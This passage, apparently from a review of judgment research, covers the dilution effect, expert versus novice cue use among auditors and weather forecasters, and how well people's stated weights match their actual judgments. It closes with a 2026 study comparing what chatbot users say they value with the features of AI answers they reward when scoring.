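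Researchers disagree about why irrelevant details weaken people's judgments. One explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and a finance director who golfs seems a little less like a typical fraudster. If so, irrelevant details need not always weaken a judgment. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that such details can strengthen a judgment when they make someone seem more typical of a category.

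A second explanation is that people in ordinary conversation normally mention things for a reason, so a listener who hears about the golf assumes that it matters. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* presents an experiment on product information to support this. If this is right, some dilution would be an artefact of experiments, in which a researcher deliberately supplies useless facts. But the explanation might apply quite well to chatbots, because a reader may assume that everything in an answer is there for a reason.

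*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* suggests that the error may instead lie in the judgment people make before they hear the irrelevant fact. When people have only one piece of evidence, they may assume that any missing evidence would point the same way, and so overrate the evidence they have. An irrelevant fact would take the place of the missing evidence and move their judgment closer to the right answer.

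#### Tests on auditors

Irrelevant information also affects professional auditors' judgments. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews the earlier experiments. Hackenbrack (1992) found that auditors judged the risk of fraud less extremely when irrelevant evidence accompanied relevant evidence. In two later experiments, holding auditors accountable for their judgments did not change the effect, but time pressure reduced it in one of them, perhaps because people in a hurry have to decide what to skip. Perry (2015) also found that irrelevant information about a client changed the judgments of 149 auditors and other accounting professionals.

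Experience seems to help people ignore irrelevant evidence. Shelton (1999), in *The effect of experience on the use of irrelevant evidence*, asked auditors whether a company was likely to stay in business. Irrelevant evidence diluted the judgments of audit seniors but not those of managers and partners. Seniors are trained professionals, so basic qualification evidently isn't enough to prevent dilution.

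Eilifsen and colleagues tested a different remedy, changing how auditors express their judgments. Their main sample was 108 graduate students in auditing, 70 of them practising auditors. Some estimated the probability of fraud, and others estimated how many companies out of a given number would be fraudulent. All first saw three facts that pointed to fraud, then three that supposedly had no bearing on it. When the irrelevant facts were favourable to the company, estimates fell by an average of 25 percentage points in the group estimating probabilities and 8 in the group estimating numbers of companies. With neutral or unfavourable facts, the two groups did not differ significantly. The favourable facts matter most in practice because a manager who is hiding a fraud has an incentive to supply them.

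However, lowering these estimates was not necessarily a mistake. Without the three relevant facts, the statistics in the case implied a probability of fraud of about 8%. The probability group's first estimates differed from that figure by an average of 54 percentage points, and nearly all were above it. The three relevant facts justified an estimate higher than 8%, but nobody calculated how much higher. Some auditors may therefore have made their estimates more accurate, though for a bad reason.

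Besides making a good impression, the padding in the long ibuprofen answer could dilute the effect of the dosing error on a rater. Someone who realised that 800 milligrams every four hours was too much might still mark the answer down less than if it had stated the dose alone. The audit experiments make this plausible, though they measured estimates of risk, not ratings of text.

### Whether experts' cues are valid

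Dilution is an error only if the extra facts are irrelevant, and experts often disagree about relevance. Before their experiment, Eilifsen and colleagues asked seven experienced audit managers to classify 41 factors taken from auditing sources. The managers unanimously identified only five as signs of fraud. The experiment used three of those five, and a third of the people who completed it (58 of 174) classified at least one of the three as no sign of fraud. Official lists can also be unreliable. Bell and Carcello (2000) checked "red flags" from auditing standards against real cases and found that some, such as high turnover among managers, predicted fraud poorly.

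Most of the studies above rely on opinion to decide what is relevant. Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad treated net income as the most relevant cue because auditors widely agree that it is. Lebsack used relevance ratings from a pilot study, and McCormack and colleagues used scenarios in which two senior specialists had decided which features mattered. Johnson measured accuracy against a composite ranking of the applicants by 32 hospitals, which is also the opinion of other selectors. (One undergraduate's ratings fitted that ranking better than two of the 12 physicians' ratings did.) Such studies show how novices differ from experts, but they cannot by themselves show that the experts' cues are valid.

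Judges can agree without being accurate, as the drug example showed. Suppose a group of experts relies on a cue as heavily as the partners relied on net income, but the cue correlates with the criterion at only 0.1. The experts will agree with each other as closely as the partners did, but if they pick up nothing else of value, their achievement will be about 0.09 (0.87 × 0.1). Larrick and Feiler make the same point with an astrologer, who may reason coherently about the stars but still predict nothing.

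The objection has less force for materiality, which is partly a matter of professional convention, and little force in physics, where the laws of mechanics determine which principle solves a problem. Real estate is a useful test because researchers could make some cues uninformative by design. Spence and Brucks (1997) asked 67 certified appraisers and 68 trainees to value a house by comparing it with three others on 17 features. The houses were identical on three of the features, so those features could not explain any difference in price. According to Lebsack, the appraisers rated such features as less influential than the trainees did, used less information overall, and came closer to the real sale price. Here experts did discard irrelevant cues, but they were overconfident. Their price ranges contained the true price less often than the trainees' wider ranges did.

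In other fields, expertise seems to improve accuracy little or not at all. Goldberg (1959) asked clinical psychologists, doctoral students and hospital secretaries to identify which patients had brain damage from drawings the patients had made in a standard test. Half of the 30 patients had brain damage, so guessing would be right half the time. The four psychologists were right 65% of the time, the ten students 70%, and the eight secretaries, who had never used the test, 67%.

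Camerer and Johnson (1991) used the term "process-performance paradox" for the finding that experts know more than novices and search for information differently, yet in many fields predict little better. Yates, McDaniel and Brown studied evidence that naive people sometimes forecast share prices even better than sophisticated ones. Knowledge could make forecasts worse in such a task if it suggests more cues and none of them is valid. For example, a finance student who sees significance in a company's debt, its new product and a rumour about its chief executive has three reasons to move away from a cautious forecast, and all three may be noise.

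In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) tried to reconcile the favourable and unfavourable views of experts. Researchers with unfavourable views had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those with favourable views had mostly studied experts in stable subjects, such as physics. He proposed that competence depends on the task as well as on the expert's knowledge, skills, temperament and strategies. Experts are more likely to do well when the subject is stable and predictable, when similar problems recur and can be broken into parts, and when the experts find out how their judgments turned out. Physicians, nurses and auditors did well at some parts of their work and poorly at others.

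Larrick and Feiler give the most weight to predictability and feedback. They also point out that an expert may be competent at one question but not at a closely related one. A financial analyst can say what a company's shares should cost, given its earnings and the prices of other shares, but has almost no chance of consistently predicting how the price will change. By the same reasoning, a physician may be excellent at judging whether a dose is dangerous but mediocre at judging whether a particular patient will follow the advice.

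The physician in the drug case can know that an ibuprofen overdose is harmful even though many physicians never learn what happened to their patients. Medical schools teach the results of thousands of past studies, so individuals can know which cues are valid even when their own feedback is poor. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. They also note that physicians accepted bloodletting for centuries, so a profession can pass on mistakes too. When an expert says that a feature of an AI answer matters, it therefore helps to ask what evidence supports the claim. A claim about a drug dose may rest on a clinical trial, but there may be few confirmed cases for checking a supposed sign that an AI agent is scheming, and agreement among researchers would be much weaker evidence.

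## Reading cues and weighing them

A rater who knows that a drug's dose matters may still misread the dose or give it too little weight. To find out what experts add, researchers have to test choosing, reading and weighing cues separately, and few have done so.

### What Dawes thought experts were for

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) argued that people, especially experts, are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. Coding means turning observations into values, so it includes reading cues. In his view, a formula can do the integrating, but an expert has to choose which cues go into it and decide whether a high value on each is a good or bad sign.

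Dawes's formula for marital happiness shows how much the choice of cues can achieve. It subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex, without estimating a weight for either. Among 42 couples, only two of the 30 who called themselves happy argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. But Harford (2026) points out in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that some expertise is already "smuggled into the choice of variables", since Dawes chose relevant cues rather than something like the rainfall in Nigeria.

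Dawes also cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. The doctors had evidently identified useful information in the biopsies but combined it poorly in their overall ratings.

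Most of Dawes's other examples gave people cues that someone else had already chosen and measured, such as test scores and college grades. These studies can show that people combine cues badly, but not that they choose or read cues well. They also compare people with formulas, so they leave open whether experts weigh cues better than novices do, even if a formula beats both.

Others have concluded, more strongly, that experience matters only for choosing cues, and that novices might judge like experts once they are given the right ones. If so, a developer could ask physicians which features of an answer about a drug matter, then have laypeople judge the answers.

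### Auditors choosing and weighing cues

Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, tested this idea. Earlier studies had found few differences between experienced and inexperienced auditors when they judged a company's internal controls, the checks meant to prevent errors in its accounts. Bonner suspected that the tasks in these studies were too easy. In one study, the researchers chose and measured all the cues themselves, and the auditors gave most weight to whether different employees handled different duties, which is one of the first things auditors learn to look for.

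Bonner therefore used two tasks. *Control risk* is the risk that a company's controls will miss a serious error, and auditors learn to assess it early in their careers. *Analytical risk* is the risk that the auditor's own analytical procedures, such as comparing recorded sales with the sales that other data predict, will miss the error. Only the more senior auditors had much training or practice in assessing it. They should do better than their juniors on both tasks if they are simply cleverer or more careful, but the gap should be wider for analytical risk if they have specific knowledge.

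#### Choosing cues

The first experiment involved 66 auditors from two national firms, 28 with nearly seven years of experience on average and 38 with about two. Each read a short description of a manufacturer and a list of 16 cues for one of the two tasks, eight of them relevant, and marked each cue as relevant or irrelevant. For analytical risk, one relevant cue was the number of independent sources of data behind the expected sales figures. An irrelevant one was the method of projecting errors from a sample to all the accounts, which belongs to a different kind of audit test. Bonner chose irrelevant cues that resembled the relevant ones, so that auditors couldn't identify them by wording alone. Auditors gained a point for each relevant cue they marked relevant and lost a point for each irrelevant cue they marked relevant, so a perfect score was 8 and marking every cue relevant scored 0.

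Experience made no significant difference on control risk at either firm, and it helped on analytical risk at only one. That firm's audit manual contained a form for assessing analytical risk, with extensive instructions that included which cues were relevant. The other firm had no such form and gave less guidance. Its experienced auditors recognised the relevant cues just as well but also accepted many more irrelevant ones, so several years of practice had apparently not taught them which cues to ignore.

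The manuals are a plausible explanation, but Bonner didn't vary them, and the two firms may have differed in many other ways. The difference between the firms in the effect of experience also fell just short of statistical significance. The auditors worked from a ready-made list of cues, so the experiment tested how well they judged relevance, not whether they would have thought of the cues unprompted.

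#### Weighing cues

In the second experiment, another 64 auditors from the same firms, 23 of them experienced, assessed risk in 16 invented cases. Each case listed five relevant cues and gave each a value of high or low, so the auditors did not have to choose among the cues and barely had to interpret them. Bonner estimated each auditor's captured weights and compared every pair of auditors who had done the same task, using the lens model equation with the second auditor in place of the criterion. In this comparison, G measures how closely the two auditors agree on the weights.

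| | Agreement on weights (G) | Consistency | Agreement on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical risk, experienced | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Analytical risk, inexperienced | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Control risk, experienced | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Control risk, inexperienced | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.44 |

The inexperienced auditors agreed so little about analytical risk because they followed different rules. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, since individually they were nearly as consistent as the experienced auditors.

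An agreement of 0.20 is very low. Because the five cues were uncorrelated across Bonner's cases, we can calculate how much agreement different kinds of ignorance would produce. If every auditor had relied on a single cue picked at random, the average agreement would have been 0.20. If every auditor had known which way each cue pointed but picked the sizes of the weights at random, as Dawes did for some of his formulas, it would have been about 0.70. Estimating weights from only 16 cases lowers all the measured figures somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between 0.70 and 0.20. So the inexperienced auditors probably disagreed about more than the exact weights. Some may have relied mainly on one or two cues, or taken a cue to point the wrong way.

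This result suggests that a novice needs more than the right list of cues. These auditors had the list, with the values filled in, and experience still made a large difference at both firms. It made less difference to choosing cues, where Dawes would have expected it to matter most. Dawes could reply that experts are also needed to judge whether a cue counts for or against a conclusion, and that this knowledge alone could produce nearly as much agreement as the experienced auditors showed. Even so, a novice would need that knowledge as well as the list.

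The more serious limitation is that Bonner measured agreement, not accuracy. The cases were invented and had no true level of risk, so nobody can tell whether the experienced auditors' weights were better. Bonner defends agreement as a substitute, partly because Ashton had found that it was associated with accuracy in two accounting studies. But Bonner acknowledges that audit firms design their training to promote consensus. Such training could lead auditors to adopt similar weights that are no better than their original ones. If equal weights predict about as well as most others, as Dawes argued, the agreement may have added little accuracy.

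The size of the gap is also less certain than the reported significance level of 0.01 suggests, because the test treated 521 pairs of auditors as independent observations when they came from only 64 people. The gap appeared only in captured weights. When Bonner asked the auditors to rank the cues, experienced and inexperienced auditors agreed about equally well.

### Forecasting hail from supplied cues

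Unlike audit judgments, hail forecasts can be checked against what happened. *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) brings together several studies of weather forecasters. In one, led by Thomas Stewart, seven research meteorologists estimated the probability that a storm would produce hail within 30 minutes. They judged 75 radar scans without seeing the images, using six cues that another meteorologist had drawn from each scan, including the strength of the radar echo at two heights and the amount of rotation in the storm.

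The forecasters agreed closely, with a median correlation of 0.86, and most gave much the same answers when 25 of the scans were repeated. But their forecasts were poor. Stewart and his colleagues compared each forecaster's squared errors with those from ignoring the radar and always giving the base rate, the proportion of scans in the sample that hail followed (about 15%). Four of the seven forecasters did worse than the base rate, and six did worse for severe hail.

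The forecasters could partly distinguish more dangerous storms from less dangerous ones, as their forecasts correlated with hail at between 0.35 and 0.48. Their main fault was overestimating the chance of hail. The published bias scores imply that four of the seven gave it an average probability between 37% and 51%. This kind of error does not affect correlations, so it did not reduce the forecasters' measured agreement. It would also matter less when a rater compares two AI answers, because someone who scores everything too generously can still prefer the better one.

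These forecasters would probably have done better in their normal work. They complained that they needed to know how each storm had developed and what surrounded it. Hail followed only 11 of the 75 scans, and severe hail only four, so a few storms could change the scores considerably. Observers probably also missed some hail, which would make a correct forecast look like a false alarm.

#### False agreement

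The forecasters agreed even though they weighed the cues differently, which the researchers call "false agreement". Most relied mainly on the strength of the radar echo. One gave the most weight to rotation, but that person's forecasts still correlated with the others' at 0.75 to 0.88. The cues were all positively correlated, so most sensible weightings gave similar answers. The forecasters would disagree most about storms with conflicting cues, which are also the hardest to forecast.

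This suggests that poor weighting wasn't the forecasters' main problem. Changing the weights would not have changed the forecasts much, and the six cues may not have contained enough information. The study leaves this uncertain because the researchers did not estimate how well the best possible weights would have predicted hail.

#### A formula against 250 rules

The researchers also tested two ways of describing how the meteorologists judged: a weighted sum fitted to each person's forecasts, and a computer program called HAIL. HAIL's 250 rules came from discussions with one meteorologist and were meant to follow that person's thinking as closely as possible. The weighted sums accounted for 80% to 92% of the variance in the forecasts. They reproduced all seven meteorologists' forecasts better than HAIL did, including those of the meteorologist who had developed its rules.

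The weighted sums had an advantage in this comparison. The researchers had fitted each one to the forecasts it had to reproduce, whereas HAIL could give only five verdicts, three of which translated into almost the same probability of hail. HAIL was also about as accurate as the forecasters, so its rules had some value. Still, an expert's detailed account predicted that expert's judgments less well than a simple formula did, which is a reason for caution about treating a long list of rules as a record of what an expert does.

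### Reading cues from a radar display

Two studies of microbursts tested how people read cues as well as how they weighed them. A microburst is a brief, local windstorm that can be fatal to aircraft. Forecasters agreed on six cues that a storm is about to produce a microburst. Six of the seven people in the first study gave the most weight to a *descending core*, the movement towards the ground of the part of the storm with the strongest radar echo.

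In the first study, the forecasters judged invented storms from a sheet that gave the values of all six cues. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.74, or 0.67 among the four who also took part in the second study. Lusk and Hammond (1991), in *Judgment in a dynamic task*, then had those four read the cues for themselves. The four forecasters watched recordings of six real storms, three of which produced microbursts, on the kind of radar display they used at work. At up to 25 points in these recordings, each forecaster rated the six cues and the chance of a microburst.

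| What the four forecasters judged | Average correlation between them |
|---|---|
| Winds converging near the cloud base | 0.59 |
| Winds converging above the cloud base | 0.57 |
| Chance of a microburst | 0.49 |
| Collapsing storm | 0.47 |
| Notch in the radar echo | 0.44 |
| Rotation | 0.22 |
| Descending core | 0.09 |

Agreement on the chance of a microburst fell from 0.67 to 0.49, and the forecasters hardly agreed at all about the value of the cue they had treated as most important. They had no trouble seeing the display, but they disagreed about what it meant. Three of them took notes on the strength of the echo, and when any two had both written down a value, the values nearly matched at least 93% of the time.

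Some cues require more inference than others. A forecaster can see converging winds fairly directly on the screen. To decide whether a core is descending, a forecaster has to compare echoes at 13 heights across successive scans, two and a half minutes apart. As more scans came in, agreement rose for most cues, including from 0.29 to 0.81 for collapsing storms, but it stayed below 0.2 for descending cores. Confidence was not a guide to agreement, since two of the four forecasters were about 90% confident in their cue ratings on average.

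Dawes was therefore too optimistic about coding, at least for cues like this one. Deciding whether a core is descending means combining many readings into one value, which is itself a small overall judgment. If people combine information badly, as Dawes believed, they may do so while reading a single cue, before any formula can help. But Einhorn's doctors read useful cues from biopsies, so the difficulty must depend on the cue.

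The forecasters also agreed more about the chance of a microburst than about four of the six cues, so people don't always agree more about the parts of a judgment than about the whole. Agreement could vary in a similar way with AI answers. Two physicians who read the same answer will both find the figure of 800 milligrams, as the forecasters found the same echo strengths. They may agree much less about whether the answer is "appropriately cautious", because each has to decide what to look for and how to combine what they find.

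This evidence is thin, however, because it comes from four people and six storms, and several of the ratings were made minutes apart on the same storm. Agreement may have dropped partly because the task switched from invented storms to real ones. If few of the six storms had a clearly descending core, the correlation for that cue would also have been low for a purely statistical reason. Six storms were too few to measure anyone's accuracy.

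Even so, the researchers thought the disagreement was serious enough to recommend that the forecasters write down a definition of each cue and test whether they could apply it consistently. To the researchers' surprise, the forecasters kept rating the cues in later work without looking into why they disagreed. One of the four forecasters had also served as the expert for a computer system that forecast microbursts. Hammond and Lusk point out that the system would have made different forecasts if its developers had used a different forecaster.

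### What agreement can establish

The gap between experts and novices can arise at different steps. Among Bonner's auditors, experience mattered more for weighing cues than for recognising relevant ones, and it mattered most on the task that juniors had not yet learned. The weather studies included no novices, so they show only where experts have trouble. Experts had difficulty in reading the microburst cues that required the most inference, and in judging how likely hail was from limited information.

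Low agreement is strong evidence of a problem. If four people's ratings of a cue correlate with each other at only 0.09 on average, their average correlation with the true value can't be higher than 0.56. High agreement, however, doesn't guarantee accuracy. The hail forecasters' median correlation with one another was 0.86, but no forecaster's predictions correlated with hail at more than 0.48.

Experts who agree are sometimes also right. Stewart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, found that forecasters agreed closely on temperature and precipitation and that their forecasts were highly accurate. Agreement alone would not have shown that these forecasts were good and the hail forecasts poor.

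## What judges can report about their own cue use

Rankings alone would not have shown how differently Bonner's junior auditors weighed the cues. A developer could be misled in the same way by asking physicians which features of a drug answer matter, or by asking raters why they preferred one answer. People's *stated weights*, the importance they say they give each cue, may not match how they actually use the cues.

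### Comparing statements with judgments

After someone has judged the cases, researchers ask how important each cue was and compare the answers with the captured weights. Often the person divides 100 points among the cues, but sometimes they only rank them, and the researcher converts the ranks into weights. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reviews several conversions. In the simplest, three ranked cues get 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 of the weight. A physician who ranks dose first, contraindications second and length last would seem to give length 17% of the weight, even if they ignore it.

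Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight studies as making two attempts to recover a judge's rule, one by statistically analyzing the judge's decisions and one by asking the judge. Either attempt can go wrong, so a mismatch between the results doesn't prove that the judge lacks insight.

The answer also depends on which number counts as the captured weight. It could be the slope, which is how far the verdict moves when the cue changes by a fixed amount, or the share of the variance in the verdicts that the cue explains. Suppose the layperson in the drug case, whose captured weights were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, divides 100 points in those proportions.

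| | Dose | Contraindication | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points the layperson gives | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| Share of the slopes | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Share of the explained variance | 7% | 2% | 91% |

This person has perfect insight when judged by slopes, but has exaggerated the minor cues and understated the main one when judged by explained variance. The results differ only because explained variance depends on the squares of the weights, and squaring increases the ratio between unequal weights.

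Correlating stated weights with captured weights can hide a real difference between them. John and Edwards give the example of two judges, one with weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 and the other with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999. The two sets correlate perfectly, even though the first judge nearly ignores the second cue and the other weights both cues almost equally.

### The standard finding and the case against it

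*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed the research on how people use information and concluded that there were "serious discrepancies between subjective and computed relative weights". People reported using more cues, and weighting them more evenly, than their judgments showed. In a 1970 study by Summers and colleagues, for example, people predicted the growth of poor countries from four facts about each. Their stated weights were more even than the weights computed from their predictions, and they reported using far more of the facts than detectably affected those predictions.

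One of the two stockbrokers whom Slovic studied in 1968 chose the study's 11 factors himself, as the minimum on which he could comfortably base a recommendation, and gave an elaborate reason for each. When he then rated 128 invented companies, only six of the factors had a significant effect of their own on his ratings.

But some factors influenced the first broker in combination. He thought a high dividend was a good sign when profit margins were falling and a bad sign when they were rising. When Slovic included such combinations and measured influence by how far the ratings moved, the broker's stated weights came very close to those captured from his ratings. The second broker's stated weights were less accurate. When Slovic measured influence by shares of variance instead, both brokers seemed to have poor insight.

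John and Edwards argued that much of the supposed lack of insight came from this choice of measure. They cited an experiment in which Brehmer and Qvarnström told people how much more to count one of two cues than the other. The slopes in people's judgments matched the instruction, but the shares of variance did not, so slopes are probably what people mean by "weight". John and Edwards concluded that the 1971 verdict was no longer justified, if it ever had been.

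Their objection explains the uneven weights better than it explains the number of cues. Squaring can't explain why Summers's participants named cues that had no detectable effect, although a small effect is easy to miss when someone has judged few cases.

It also matters how well stated weights predict a person's verdicts. Cook and Stewart (1975) had people judge applicants for financial aid, described by three cues, and applicants to graduate school, described by seven. They collected stated weights in seven ways, which all worked about equally well. The table shows how well each kind of weight predicted people's own verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

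| | Financial aid (3 cues) | Graduate school (7 cues) |
|---|---|---|
| Captured weights | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Stated weights, average of seven methods | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Equal weights | 0.62 | 0.39 |

People evidently knew something about their weights, since equal weights predicted their verdicts clearly less well than stated weights did. But stated weights fell further behind captured ones when there were seven cues, and an AI answer has many more than seven features that could influence a rater. The comparison somewhat favours captured weights because Cook and Stewart fitted them to the same verdicts that the weights were then used to predict.

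### Whether experts know their own weights

The evidence is mixed on whether experts describe their judgments better than novices do. Oskamp (1967) asked 21 clinical psychologists and 24 graduate students to decide from 200 personality test profiles whether each patient was in hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. The judges' stated weights for the test's 13 scales were close to the scales' correlations with both their own judgments and the true diagnosis. Oskamp concluded that the judges "knew what they were doing".

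This test is rather lenient, though, because some of the scales were highly correlated. If a psychologist used only one scale of a correlated pair but claimed to use both, the claim would look correct.

In a 1972 study by Slovic and colleagues, stockbrokers described their own cue use less accurately than students did. Both groups rated stocks on eight factors. The average weights the students stated correlated at 0.79 with those captured from their ratings, compared with only 0.34 for the brokers. The study measured a factor's influence by how far the ratings moved, so the objection about squaring doesn't apply. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate stocks and still knew what steps they were taking, while the brokers did it more or less automatically. If that is right, the people whose judgments developers most want to copy may be among the worst at describing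 how they make them. But a correlation across eight factors is a fragile basis for that conclusion, and group averages may hide differences between individuals.

Huber and colleagues (1971) got a similar result with people rating jobs. Among people with job experience, captured weights predicted ratings better than stated weights did (0.80 against 0.62). Among people without it, stated weights did better (0.67 against 0.41). John and Edwards took this as support for the idea that inexperienced people report their weights better, but stated weights predicted almost equally well in both groups. The big difference was in how well captured weights predicted ratings, perhaps because the inexperienced people rated jobs less consistently.

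The same study also suggests that captured weights shouldn't be treated as the truth about what someone wants. All 30 participants later took real jobs. Their stated weights had ranked the job they took first for 18 of them, while their captured weights had done so for only nine.

#### Doctors

Rheumatologists seem to have stable rules that they could in principle describe. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, Kirwan and Currey asked seven rheumatologists to judge twice, a year apart, whether 50 patients described on paper had improved or deteriorated. The two sets of judgments correlated at 0.70, nearly as high as the 0.76 for repeated judgments on the same occasion. Judgments predicted from the doctors' captured weights were even more stable, at 0.83. In a 1986 paper, however, Kirwan and other colleagues concluded that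 rheumatologists could not describe their true rules for assessing the disease. Given how stable the judgments were, changes of mind from month to month are unlikely to be the main reason.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a study that recorded which information 30 British family doctors looked at while deciding whether to prescribe a treatment. The doctors' ratings of how much each item influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not their captured weights. They may have known what they paid attention to without knowing how much it changed their decisions. For instance, a doctor might remember checking every patient's age without realizing that age rarely changed the prescription.

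If raters are like these doctors, a rater who says the dose mattered most in an answer may be truthfully reporting that they checked it, but the statement would be weaker evidence that a wrong dose lowered their score.

### Recognising a rule without being able to describe it

Most of these studies asked people to put numbers on something they may never have quantified. Many people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do so. People's knowledge of their own judgments might be similar. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that judges can often recognise their own captured weights when they see them among other people's. So at least some of the poor self-reports may be due to how researchers asked.

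In the first study of family doctors, 32 doctors took a similar test, in which they tried to find their own rules in sets that included other doctors' rules. They were no better at finding the weights they had stated than the weights researchers had estimated from their prescriptions. If the estimated weights had described the doctors poorly, or in a way they couldn't understand, the stated weights should have been easier to find.

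However, recognizing your own weights takes less knowledge than describing them. A rater who knows only that they care unusually little about length could pick their weights out of ten sets if no other set gave length a small weight. They might still have no idea how much they weigh dose relative to tone. Passing a recognition test therefore shows that people know something distinctive about their judgments, but it doesn't show that they could supply weights accurate enough for a formula.

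People also appear more insightful when researchers use better methods. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked Americans to make 100 choices between two homes or two films that varied on nine attributes, then to say how much each attribute counted. The stated weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices at an average of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

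Morris and colleagues attribute some of the older results to the assumption that everyone uses a weighted sum. Only 40% of their participants used one. The rest simplified the choice, for example by picking whichever option was best on one attribute. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were probably not just inferring their weights from those choices.

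These participants chose according to their own tastes and saw the attributes labeled on a screen. A rater reading an answer about ibuprofen sees no labeled attributes. Participants who saw "kitchen quality" on the screen 100 times can probably report its influence on their choices more easily than a rater can report the influence of a confident tone that nobody mentioned.

### Relevance and weight

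Experts who state a cue's weight may be describing their own judgments, but calling a cue relevant is a claim about the criterion. A physician may be right that contraindications bear on whether an answer is safe, even if the physician's own scores barely respond to them. Research on self-insight therefore doesn't discredit what experts say about relevance. Checking such a claim requires comparing the cue with the criterion, not with the expert's verdicts.

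How much weight people gave an attribute in a choice is easy to confuse with how much they now think it matters, because they use the word "important" for both. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, took care to ask people about the weights they had used in choices they had just made. Someone writing instructions for grading AI answers usually needs to know a third thing, how much each feature *should* count. An honest and self-aware physician could give a different answer to each of these three questions.

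Five of the 11 factors on the broker's list had no significant effect of their own on his ratings, so the list was a poor summary of how he judged. It could still have been a good list of what predicts share prices. Slovic's study can't show whether it was, because the companies were invented and had no future share prices.

Experts who list cues may well include some that hardly matter, which can mislead anyone who treats all the cues as equally important. More detail doesn't necessarily help. The 250-rule hail program reproduced its own expert's forecasts less well than a weighted sum did. Rankings leave out even more, since two of Bonner's juniors could have ranked the cues identically and still disagreed about how much more the first counted than the second, or about whether a high value was a good sign.

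### What people say they want from a chatbot

In an October 2026 study, Chen and colleagues compared the qualities people said they wanted in AI answers with those they rewarded when scoring answers. They analysed the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people in 35 countries rated how important various qualities were to them, then each had a few conversations with AI models. The analysis covered seven of these qualities, including being factual, safe and helpful. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the same question, and the participant scored each answer out of 100, which produced 29,347 scored answers. Because each comparison involves one person and one question, differences between people or topics can't explain the results.

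Chen and colleagues measured 12 features of the text, seven designed as proxies for the seven qualities in the survey and five that the survey had not mentioned. The table gives some of the captured weights. Each weight is the change in score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, holding the other features and the model constant.

| Feature of the answer | Points | In the survey? |
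|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | No |
| Similarity to the question | +3.69 | Stands in for "helpful" |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | No |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 | Stands in for "safe" |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 | No |

Length had the largest weight, though nobody had asked participants about it. The typical answer was only 57 words long.

#### Stated priorities

If people know what they reward, those who say a quality matters more to them should give it more weight when they score answers. On the text measures, participants whose stated priority was one standard deviation higher gave the matching feature only 0.09 points more weight on average, which was not distinguishable from zero.

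The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness by how other participants had perceived each model's answers. Participants who gave a quality higher priority gave higher scores to models that others had found strong on that quality, with an average rise of 0.93 points. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it wasn't just a general preference for good models.

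So the first result may reflect poor measurement more than poor self-knowledge. The proxy for "factual and informative" was a count of numbers and capitalised words, which had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer. Length was more clearly related. Participants who say they value facts may be reporting truthfully what they look for, yet still favour long answers because length makes an answer seem factual. Their statements would not reveal this, because participants name the quality they value and not the cue they use to infer it.

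The evidence from perceptions also has weaknesses. It describes whole models rather than particular answers, and the seven qualities correlated with each other at an average of 0.92 across the 21 models. Averaging many people's perceptions is also more reliable than counting words in one answer, which could explain part of the contrast. Chen and colleagues planned the test of the text measures before running it, but added the full comparison between kinds of measure later.

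#### Requests and reasons

Participants could also write comments after each conversation, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. These requests predicted the weight participants gave length better than the survey did. People who had more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length 0.78 points less weight for each standard deviation in how often they asked. This was also true when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities among the seven qualities did not detectably predict the weight they gave length.

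Even so, 0.78 is small compared with 5.56. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that length would stop raising the scores a participant gave only if they asked for shorter answers in about nine out of ten conversations. Many people who asked for brevity probably still rewarded length to some extent. The researchers' method of finding requests missed about four in five, mostly indirect ones such as a wish for more examples, so the true relation could be stronger or weaker.

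After each conversation, participants also rated their reasons for preferring the answer they had scored highest. These ratings had an association of 0.55 with how well participants thought the answer had done on the same quality, but only 0.03 with the matching text feature and 0.05 with length. Someone who says "I chose it because it was factual" is therefore mostly reporting an impression. The explanation doesn't show which features produced that impression, a problem that also arises when model graders explain their scores. Participants gave their reasons and impressions at the same time, after the conversation, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

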